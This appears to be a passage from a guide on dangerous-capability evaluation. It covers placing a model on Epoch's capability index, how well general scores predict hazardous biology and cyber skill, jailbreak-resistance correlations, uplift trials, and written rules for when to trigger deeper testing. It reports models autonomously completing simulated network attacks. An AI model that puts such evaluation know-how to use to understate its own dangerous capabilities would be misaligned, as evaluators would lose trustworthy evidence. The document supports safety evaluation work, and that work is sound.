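With a slope of 1 and 400 questions, the standard error of the capability estimate is 0.10 at a score of 50%, 0.23 at 95% and 0.50 at 99%. The estimate therefore gets much less precise as scores approach 100%.

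The choice of benchmarks is often a larger source of error. In the three-benchmark example, 400 questions each would give C a standard error of only about 0.06 when the scores agree. More questions would do nothing about the gap between 1 and 2.5 after the third score changes. An evaluator can estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means refitting the equation many times on randomly resampled results to see how much the answer moves. Epoch AI used 500 bootstrap samples in its analysis of index data from 1 September 2026. That dataset includes these reference points:

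| Model | Released | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 |
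| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by Epoch |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |

The values for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 are only 1.3 points apart, which fits CAISI's finding that the two models have similar general capabilities. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch uses it to set the scale, not because its capability is known exactly.

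*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives more recent scores for frontier models. As of 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, scored 174 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Epoch had just changed how it calculates the index, although this moved scores by only about a point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and compare models directly. The Bayesian method gives each language model's capability a probability distribution, so Epoch can now estimate a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities are more useful than checking whether two intervals overlap, particularly for an evaluator who wants to know whether a new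 model is weaker than its reference model.

In any method based on this equation, the expected score never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score implies infinite capability unless the analyst clips it (replaces it with a slightly lower score). On a benchmark with a slope of 1, clipping to 99% implies a capability 4.6 units above the difficulty, and clipping to 99.9% implies 6.9. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new index is sensitive to this choice. The strongest models probably have the most perfect scores, so their values need the most caution.

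The intervals also leave out any bias that affects many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher, or about 3 points on the public scale, on benchmarks that large developers advertise. The difference was not statistically significant, but a bias of that size would be as large as the margin of error on many models. Epoch also warns of some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

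### Principal components

The ECI assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. Principal component analysis (PCA) offers a way to test this assumption. The analyst first puts every benchmark on a common scale by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation. The next step is to find the weighted sum of these standardised scores that differs most from model to model:

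P = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ

Here each z is a model's standardised score on one of p benchmarks, each w is a weight, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Each later component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variance, a single number can summarise the scores with little loss of information.

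Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied PCA to language-model benchmarks in 2024, and newer studies have also found one dominant component. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of frontier models, the first component explains 79.4% of the variance in scores. In the paper's parallel analysis, only this component explains more variance than its counterpart in random data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure of 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using factor analysis, a related method.

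A model could easily be average on most benchmarks and excellent on one, even when the first component explains about 80% of the variance. If p benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component explains (1 + (p − 1)r) / p of the variance. The figures in *One Capability or Many?* imply 12 benchmarks, so a share of 79.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78 between any two. One benchmark would then account for only about 60% of the variance in another, since 0.78² is roughly 0.6.

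The dominant component may also reflect the benchmarks as much as the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the agreement between benchmarks as a limitation of current evaluation, because many of them measure the same thing. Adding a seventh benchmark similar to the first six would increase the Model X team's confidence in the index without covering any new ability.

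Ho and colleagues cite Burnham (2025), who analyzed essentially the same data and found that two components explain most of the variance. The first roughly matches the ECI. He named the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a common pattern in Claude models at the time.

PCA has two practical disadvantages for the Model X team. Standard PCA needs a complete table of scores, so the team would have to run every reference model on every benchmark or fill the gaps with guesses. PCA also treats all variation in scores as variation in ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that this forces measurement error into the capability estimate, whereas factor analysis allows each benchmark its own error. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) prefers factor analysis for a similar reason, since one erratic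 benchmark can dominate a principal component.

Different methods of combining scores into a single number usually rank models in the same order but can give different gaps between them. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared two capability scales for 14 models. The two rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97), but the four strongest models spanned 0.42 on one scale and 0.13 on the other. Switching scales changed 30% of the paper's verdicts. An evaluator can therefore trust a ranking more than a claim that one model is twice as far behind the frontier as another.

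### Keeping a profile

An evaluator can report a separate level for each ability instead of a single number. Epoch does this for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, with at least two benchmarks in each. It scales these values to match the general index, so a model with a mathematics value of 160 does as well in mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with a general index of 160.

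Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a general index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, with values of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general index, 164, but a higher software value, 167, so a team choosing a reference model for a strong programmer would do better with Fable 5.1.

Similar differences appear among lower-ranked models. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmark tests, released six indices for fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Claude Fable 5 led in every field, but that models below the top tier changed places from one field to another. An outsider is more likely to test one of those models than Claude Fable 5.

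Subject labels such as "mathematics" still cover several abilities. A word problem may require a model to understand a long text, work out which facts matter and then calculate. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, a method for rating what each question demands. According to *Scales++* (2025), ADeLe has 18 rubrics for abilities and kinds of knowledge, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science and awareness of what one does not know. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each rubric.

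An evaluator can then group the questions by their rating on one scale and see how the model's success rate falls as the demand rises. If a model gets 90% of the questions at level 2 for logical reasoning, 50% at level 3 and 15% at level 4, its level is about 3. Repeating this for every scale gives the profile. The paper also uses the ratings to predict how a model will do on new tasks, which can't be predicted from an overall score of 58% when the task is unlike the original questions.

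This approach suits an API-only team, because it needs only the questions, the model's answers and a language model to do the rating. Its main weakness is that different demands tend to occur in the same questions. A question that needs advanced mathematics usually needs careful reasoning too, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the two the model lacked. The ratings also need the same spot checks as a language model's grading.

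Profiles are noisier than a single number because each level is based on fewer questions. They also create more chances for a false alarm. If a team tested an ordinary model on 18 independent scales, each scale would have a one in twenty chance of being flagged by luck alone. The team would then flag at least one scale about 60% of the time.

A single capability score is stable, easy to compare and difficult to cherry-pick. But a strength in one area could matter more than the average when the Model X team decides where to look for dangerous capabilities. How closely general capability tracks dangerous capabilities has to be measured separately. The team should report the single score for comparison and list any results that are clearly above or below it.

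### Stating the level of Model X

The team's result might read as follows: *Model X has an index value of 155, with a 90% interval from 152 to 158, on Epoch's scale of 1 September 2026. The nearest reference models are GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It was about 11 months behind the public frontier on 15 November 2026. It is unusually strong in software engineering.*

To get an index value, the team has to connect its own benchmarks to Epoch's scale. Epoch AI says it requires at least four benchmarks for each model and now uses 41 in its general index. It also publishes the code. Only one of the team's six benchmarks, GSO, was among the 38 in the original paper. The team can connect the others through reference models whose index values it already knows.

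Suppose the reference model that scored 54% on the team's 400 questions has an index value of 153, and a weaker one with a value of 147 scores 40%. These two results are enough to solve for the slope and difficulty, which are 0.094 and 151.3. Model X's score of 58% then implies a value of 154.7. This estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 points because the questions are a sample, and the reference models' own values are uncertain by 2 or 3 points. A third or fourth reference model would show whether the curve fits. The team then repeats this for the other benchmarks, combines the results and widens the interval if they disagree.

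The team should use each model's best settings for this, because Ho and colleagues kept the highest score when a model had several. It should also name the edition of the index, because values change between editions. Astra's rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in November, and Epoch says values can shift slightly even for models with no new results. Other organisations' versions may not be comparable. *Epoch AI*, a second-hand profile of the organisation, says Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that too few results link the two versions to compare their scores directly.

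The lag is the time since a public model first reached Model X's level. GPT-5.2 Pro was the first to reach 155, on 11 December 2025, so the lag on 15 November 2026 is 11 months. Gemini 3 Pro was the first to pass 152, the lower end of the interval, which gives a lag of 12 months. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to pass 158, the upper end, which gives a lag of a little over 8 months. The team should report a lag of 8 to 12 months and note that the reference values add some uncertainty.

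Another way to calculate a lag is to divide the gap in points by the rate of progress. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Model X is 19 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its lag by this method is 16 months. This is much longer than the 11 months calculated from dates because Fable 5.2 came out about 6 points above the earlier trend. The date-based lag is better for a safety baseline because it measures how long the public has had access to models of about this strength, which a sudden advance by another developer's model doesn't change. Neither method accounts for stronger models that developers haven't released.

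To find unusual strengths, the team estimates Model X's level without one benchmark, uses that level to predict the score on that benchmark, and compares the prediction with the actual score. Including the benchmark in the estimate would make an unusual strength look smaller. In the three-benchmark example, the fit that included the odd score predicted 41%, so the excess looked like 21 points. A fit to the other two benchmarks alone predicts 27%, which makes the excess 35 points.

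The predictions from Ho and colleagues' equation are typically off by about 10 percentage points, so a score 5 points above the prediction is unremarkable. The larger errors showed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. The researchers took this as weak evidence that Anthropic had put more effort into code than into images.

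Suppose Model X's results on the other five benchmarks give it an index value of 154, which predicts a score of 25% on GSO, but it scores 45%. The 20-point difference is twice the typical prediction error, and a score of 45% corresponds to an index value of about 161, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team should first rule out cheating and contamination as far as it can. If the result holds up, it should compare Model X with GPT-5.6 Sol for risks that depend on programming and with GPT-5.2 Pro for other risks.

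## How well general capability predicts dangerous capability

Screening rests on one assumption: a model that is weak in general is unlikely to be strong in a dangerous domain. To state it exactly, let G be a model's general capability, D its ability in one dangerous domain, and T the level of D at which an evaluator would start to worry. The assumption is that for some general level g, the probability

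P(D > T | G < g)

is small enough to accept. (The vertical bar means "given that".)

The assumption is that a model with a dangerous skill will also be generally capable, so only a generally weak model with such a skill would count against it. A highly capable model that is useless at hacking is consistent with the assumption, as are two frontier models whose ranking changes from one domain to another.

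The Frontier Model Forum assumes that general capability predicts dangerous capability for models behind the frontier. This is plausible because a model that loses track of an ordinary programming task will probably also lose track of an attack on a network. The Forum makes an exception for new kinds of input and output. If a model gains one that could help with laboratory work, it may need a thorough assessment even though its general scores are below the frontier.

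Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, listed the strength of the relationship between general and dangerous capabilities as an open question in a 2025 call for research proposals. It preferred to fund direct tests of dangerous skills, such as carrying out cyberattacks, over tests of general precursors such as coding.

### Correlations with hazardous knowledge and skill

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the relationship directly while testing their suspicion that many "safety" benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and used each model's score on the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, as its general score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the scores on each safety benchmark. A rank correlation compares only the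 order of the models and equals 1 if the order is the same on both measures.

One of the safety benchmarks was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues reversed its scores so that higher meant safer. The reversed scores had correlations with general capability of −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity, so more capable models usually had more hazardous knowledge. These correlations were stronger than those between pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks, which averaged 0.675.

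With 26 models, a standard 95% interval for the biology figure runs from about 0.73 to 0.94. It should be wider because several of the models belong to the same families. The models are also old. One of the strongest, Mixtral 8x22B, scores 121 on Epoch's index, 34 points below Model X.

A more serious problem is that WMDP resembles the tests behind the general score. It correlated more closely with that score than did GPQA (0.777), an ordinary science exam. Both WMDP and the general score probably depend heavily on how many facts a model has learned. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) uses WMDP to illustrate this limitation and argues that regulators need to test what models can do as well as what they know. Ren and colleagues concluded that the potential for weaponization increases significantly as models improve, but their data support only the claim that hazardous knowledge does.

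They also tested how well the models resisted three kinds of jailbreak. The correlations between resistance and general capability ran from −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models tended to resist slightly less well, but a model's general score was a poor predictor of its resistance. This supports the JRC's proposal for separate safety benchmarks.

For dangerous skill, as opposed to knowledge, some of the most useful recent evidence comes from cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. One of them is CyScenarioBench, in which a model must complete an attack from beginning to end. Its maker, Irregular, confirmed to Epoch that results from different developers are comparable. Four of the models can be set beside a value on the general index:

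| Model | General index value | CyScenarioBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 152.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 162.5 (the value for Claude Fable 5, the version with safety classifiers) | 36.7% |

The pattern supports screening. Models only 5 points below Opus 4.8 could not finish any scenario, and a model at 140 would be very unlikely to do better. But four models are a tiny sample, and a score of 0% doesn't show how close a model came to finishing one.

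If the team draws straight lines between the points in the table, Model X's general value of 155 gives an estimated score of about 7%. Its result on GSO, the software benchmark, corresponded to a value of about 161, which gives an estimate of about 30%. If cyber skill follows programming skill more closely than it follows the overall average, the general value badly understates what Model X could do.

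### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves open

A correlation near 0.9 sounds close to certainty, but it leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose an evaluator puts general capability and dangerous capability on standard scales, so that each has a standard deviation of 1 across models. If the correlation is r, the best prediction of a model's dangerous capability from its general score has a typical error of

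√(1 − r²)

For r = 0.9, the typical error is √0.19, or about 0.44 standard deviations. Suppose the general score predicts that a model is half a standard deviation below the danger level. The model exceeds that level if the prediction is too low by more than 0.5 standard deviations, which is 0.5 / 0.44, or about 1.15 times the typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that happens about 13% of the time.

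The chance depends on both the correlation and the distance:

| Correlation | Typical error | Chance of exceeding the danger level if predicted 0.5 below | If predicted 1 below | If predicted 1.5 below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 24% | 8% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 20% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 13% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 5% | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The risk falls steeply the further a model is below the danger level. If the correlation between general and dangerous capability is 0.9, the risk at one standard deviation below that level is less than a tenth of the risk at half a standard deviation below.

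The standard deviation here comes from the whole group of models, which in most studies vary widely in capability. Ren and colleagues, for example, included Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, which is so small that it does badly at almost everything. Epoch AI's table of index values runs from 54, for a chatbot from April 2023, to 162. Any two tests will rank the weakest models in such a group below the strongest, which raises the correlation.

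An evaluator usually wants to compare models that are much closer together. The twelve models in Epoch's table that came out in July 2026 have values from 145 to 162. Among such models, the differences in general capability are small, but the errors in predicting dangerous capability are as large as before. The correlation therefore falls. If the spread of general scores in the narrower group is a fraction u of the original spread, the new correlation is

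r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.25, r′ is about 0.46. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variance in dangerous capability that the general score accounts for, which is 81% across all models but only about 21% within the narrower group.

Trends over time can create the same illusion. Nearly every ability of language models has improved since 2023, so nearly any two of them correlate across that period. The correlation would be high even if general scores couldn't help tell apart two models released in the same month.

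### Cyber skill in 2026

Results from 2026 are some evidence against the assumption that general capability predicts dangerous capability. The general capability index stayed close to its trend, while models scored well above the trend for cyberattack tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a cyber time horizon that works like METR's, but uses an 80% success rate and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then substantially exceeded both trends.

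This would have been hard to predict from the general index. The index was rising by 14 points a year while the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months, so each doubling corresponded to a rise of about 5.5 points. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. That model scores 146.9 on the index, and GPT-5.5 scores 158.7. The 11.7-point difference corresponds to about two doublings, which would give GPT-5.5 a horizon of roughly 70 minutes.

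AISI's suite has six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. At 5.5 points per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours should have required a gain of about 27 points. The prediction of 70 minutes is rough because it starts from a single model, but the error is too large for that to explain.

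Epoch AI fitted a version of its index to cyber benchmarks to compare the models on a single scale. It estimates that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 1 to 5 months) and that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was close to the trend on the general index. A straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set records in Epoch's table puts it about five weeks behind, and GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version, about six weeks ahead.

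The evidence for this divergence is limited. Epoch's September table gives no general index value for Mythos Preview, so the most striking cyber result cannot be compared with a general one. Mythos Preview may have been much better at everything. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card, reports that the model was also above trend on Anthropic's internal version of the index. According to the notes, progress was 1.86 to 4.28 times as fast after the breakpoint as before it, depending on which breakpoint is chosen. The model's exact position on that index is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. GPT-5.5 is therefore a clearer example of divergence than Mythos Preview, though its lead was smaller.

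AISI's measurements were also near their limit, because both models passed nearly all of its long tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours. AISI has timed humans on only a little over a third of its tasks. It says it is unclear whether the two results mark a new trend or an isolated break.

It is unsurprising that a general index missed a change in cyber skill. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. The current cyber version adds 34. Epoch scales the cyber values to rise at the same overall pace as the general ones, so comparing the two can reveal a sudden jump but can't show whether cyber skill is improving faster than general capability over the long run.

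Software skill seems to predict cyber skill better than the overall index does. AISI calculates from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks, at the same 80% success rate, has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. That is close to the doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks before the two new models arrived. An evaluator who wants to predict cyber skill should probably start from a model's software results and use the overall index only as a check.

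Part of the jump came from a new version of one model. AISI tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and later a newer one. The newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to finish AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks and that the April version was much stronger. A general capability score for the early checkpoint would therefore have been a poor basis for clearing the newer one.

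Even within cybersecurity, skill at one task doesn't show that a model is skilled at another. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding weaknesses is uncertain. In May 2026, reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the extra searching may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

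AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code, so this doesn't show that small models match Mythos Preview. It is still one of the few pieces of direct evidence against the screening assumption, because it suggests that a weak model can have part of a dangerous skill. Someone could run such a model thousands of times for little money.

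### Specialised models

Screening works worst for models built for one domain. Some biological models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can't answer history questions or fix a bug in Python, so a general baseline would rank them below the weakest chatbot. That result would be meaningless because the baseline doesn't test how well they work with DNA or protein sequences.

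At least one developer tests language models and biological models differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework that gives language models ordinary biology benchmarks, including WMDP's biology questions. For models trained on DNA, proteins and chemical molecules, the developer checks how well they predict and simulate biological interactions. If those results are concerning, it assesses whether the models could help design harmful substances. *The LLM Mirage* argues in the context of regulation that tests of particular tasks can catch a dangerous ability in a small specialised system as well as in a frontier model. Both sources show why a low general score can't establish how much today's biological models would help an attacker, though neither measures this directly.

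Language models can be specialized too. A developer can fine-tune an existing model for one field, which may greatly improve it there while leaving its general scores unchanged or slightly lower. In Epoch's table, the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores 119, while the larger general model Qwen2.5-72B, released a day later, scores 129. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code scores 150.5, half a point below Kimi K2.6, which was released seven weeks earlier. Any improvement in the newer model's programming ability does not show up in the general index.

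Specialisation doesn't always lower a model's general capability. GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, set a new record on the general index in February 2026, so a screen based on that index would have flagged it for dangerous-capability testing.

OpenAI now has a model solely for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Cyber. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricts it to approved security customers and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. The article doesn't explain how OpenAI made the model. An evaluator who had measured only GPT-6 Astra would have no good basis for a claim about GPT-6 Cyber.

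Specialists also undermine the assumption of normally distributed errors. Suppose the general score puts 100 models one standard deviation below the danger level, with a correlation of 0.9. Of these, 95 are ordinary models with the 1.1% risk from the table, and five are specialists with an even chance of exceeding the danger level. On average, one ordinary model and 2.5 specialists would exceed it. The overall risk would be about 3.5%, three times the table's figure, and most of it would come from the five specialists. The share of specialists here is invented, but even a small share can add more risk than all the ordinary models combined.

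Anyone can make a specialized version of an open-weight model after the evaluation. A finding that the published model lacks dangerous capabilities is therefore weak evidence that these later versions lack them.

### High scores and little practical help

A general score might be too low to reveal a danger. Human trials show the opposite problem, in which models score very well but help people much less than their scores suggest.

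The clearest example is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 5.2% of novices with models and 6.6% of those without them finished the core tasks. The models had scored well on tests of laboratory protocols, virology and cloning. Before the trial, the researchers planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, while specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% and 12%. They all overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help.

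The benefit varied by task. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in the laboratory), 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. In molecular cloning, however, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

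Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate the models' usefulness because experts write the questions. An expert knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, while a novice often can't do either. The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph for a model to look at, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

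The trial does not show that models are harmless. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of novices with models than without them reached the step. With more time, the group with models might have finished more tasks.

Models have also improved since the trial. For its first six weeks, the strongest model on the general index was OpenAI's o3, at 147. GPT-5, at 150, became available for the last two weeks. Model X is about 8 points above o3, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models trained for biology make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them.

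A trial in cybersecurity had similar results. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divided 157 participants equally between groups with and without access to AI tools. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models no newer than GPT-5. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks, and most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant. Safeguards also limited the models' help, since half of the participants with access ran into refusals.

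This trial is a weaker guide to cyber risk than its date suggests. It measured how much a model helps a person carry out an attack, but four months after it ended, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on its own. A novice's lack of skill matters much less if the model carries out the attack itself. AISI's test networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the result doesn't show that it could complete such an attack on a well-defended company.

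A high general capability score also doesn't guarantee good performance on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

These results make a high score weaker evidence of danger, because novices got only modest help from models that did very well on biology benchmarks. A low score is still as reassuring as before, since a model that does poorly on the same benchmarks would probably have helped them less.

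### Clearing, ranking and finding specialists

A general score is most useful for clearing models that are weak by a wide margin. With a correlation of 0.9 and normal errors, a model has to be about one standard deviation below the danger level before the risk that it exceeds that level falls to 1%. The evaluator also has to consider how many models will be screened this way. If a developer clears 20 models that are each half a standard deviation below, the chance that at least one exceeds the danger level is about 93%, assuming independent errors. At a full standard deviation, it is about 20%. A general-purpose model with an index value of 140 could reasonably skip an expensive cyber evaluation, since models at 153 scored zero on CyScenarioBench, but Model X, at 155, could not.

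Among frontier models, a general score is a poor way to decide which is more dangerous. Suppose two models' general scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. With the same correlation of 0.9, the expected difference in dangerous capability is 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23, while the typical error in that difference is 0.44 × √2, or about 0.62. The generally stronger model would also be the more dangerous one only about 64% of the time. The evaluator may not know which model is generally stronger, because the 90% intervals for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all include the range from 159.4 to 164.4. Lee also found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it in software. Another model's higher overall score is therefore not a good reason for the Model X team to rule out a cyber evaluation.

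A general score is almost useless for finding narrow specialists, and adding more general benchmarks doesn't help. The evaluator has to look at the domain itself, or at least at what the developer trained the model to do and how the developer markets it. The Model X team can't tell whether the unusual software result came from deliberate training. It also can't assume that programming is the only field where Model X is unusually strong, because the team left biology and security out of its six benchmarks on purpose.

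## Deciding whether deeper testing is needed

Before running the benchmarks, the team should write down what results will trigger the focused tests, because the same result can be used to justify either stopping or testing further. Model X leads the reference model by 4 points on the team's 400 questions, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 8.3 points. A team could stop because the interval includes zero, or continue to the focused tests because the lead could be as large as 8.3 points.

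Developers have more to gain from a flexible rule because focused tests take weeks and can delay a launch, and whoever picks the rule usually knows which result the company would prefer. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the frontier, makes late changes harder. A committee must approve any change at least two weeks before the developer adopts it, and the developer publishes the new text with a log of changes.

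A written rule should name the benchmarks and their versions, the settings, the reference model, the result that triggers deeper testing and the person who decides. It should also cover missing results. If a safety filter blocks a fifth of the questions on one benchmark, the team should count those questions as correct when checking whether the score triggers deeper testing.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to particular tests, but it dropped that commitment a year later. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. This is a good argument for leaving the choice of focused tests open, but a weaker one for leaving open when to run them.

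A developer can also let staff add tests to those its rule requires, but not drop any. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the official in charge of the policy could order a full assessment of a model that met none of the written criteria. The Model X team could likewise add tests for reasons nobody foresaw.

### Fixed scores

Under the simplest rule, a developer starts deeper testing when a model reaches a set score. METR's template combines several such scores. A developer that adopts it considers a model safe with respect to catastrophic risk as long as three conditions hold. The model must score below a limit on each of a handful of general benchmarks, such as HumanEval and MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam). It must also score below a limit on each of several easy-to-run tests in dangerous fields. Finally, the developer must not have trained it specially on chemical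 or biological data, such as genetic sequences. If the model fails any condition, the developer begins fuller testing.

METR leaves the limits blank but lists some scores as reference points, mostly from 2024 models. On ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. The limit should be well below both, so a developer might choose 45%.

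The quick biology and security tests, along with the question about training data, can identify narrowly specialized models that general benchmarks miss. A model trained on protein sequences would easily meet the first condition but fail the third. The developer can check the third condition without extra work, but an outside team can check it only if the developer describes the training data honestly.

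Requiring a model to stay below every limit produces false alarms. Suppose a model's true ability is 2 points below the limit on each of six benchmarks, and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. The model's score has a 21% chance of exceeding any given limit. If the errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one score exceeds its limit. METR accepts false alarms and recommends conservative limits because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities.

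Fixed score limits also get out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of METR's reference models, scores 130 on Epoch's index, 25 points below Model X. If a table's limits were based on models of that era, Model X would almost certainly exceed every general capability limit in it, as would most models released by major developers in 2026. The table would then send nearly every new model to full testing, so using it would no longer save money.

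Better frontier models alone don't justify raising the limits. If a limit marks the level of capability at which a model might help someone make a weapon, that level stays the same when better models appear. A developer needs evidence from focused tests that models above the old limit lack the dangerous ability, because raising the limit without it means accepting more risk.

An easy, saturated benchmark can still be useful here. It can't rank strong models, but a model that does badly on it is weak, which is what a developer needs to show to skip the expensive tests.

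The template also asks developers to estimate how much more training computation would take a model past the limits, and to consult an outside auditor about their scores and forecasts every three to six months. Arranging expert testers takes time, so forecasting that the next model will cross a limit is more useful than finding out after training.

### Leading indicators

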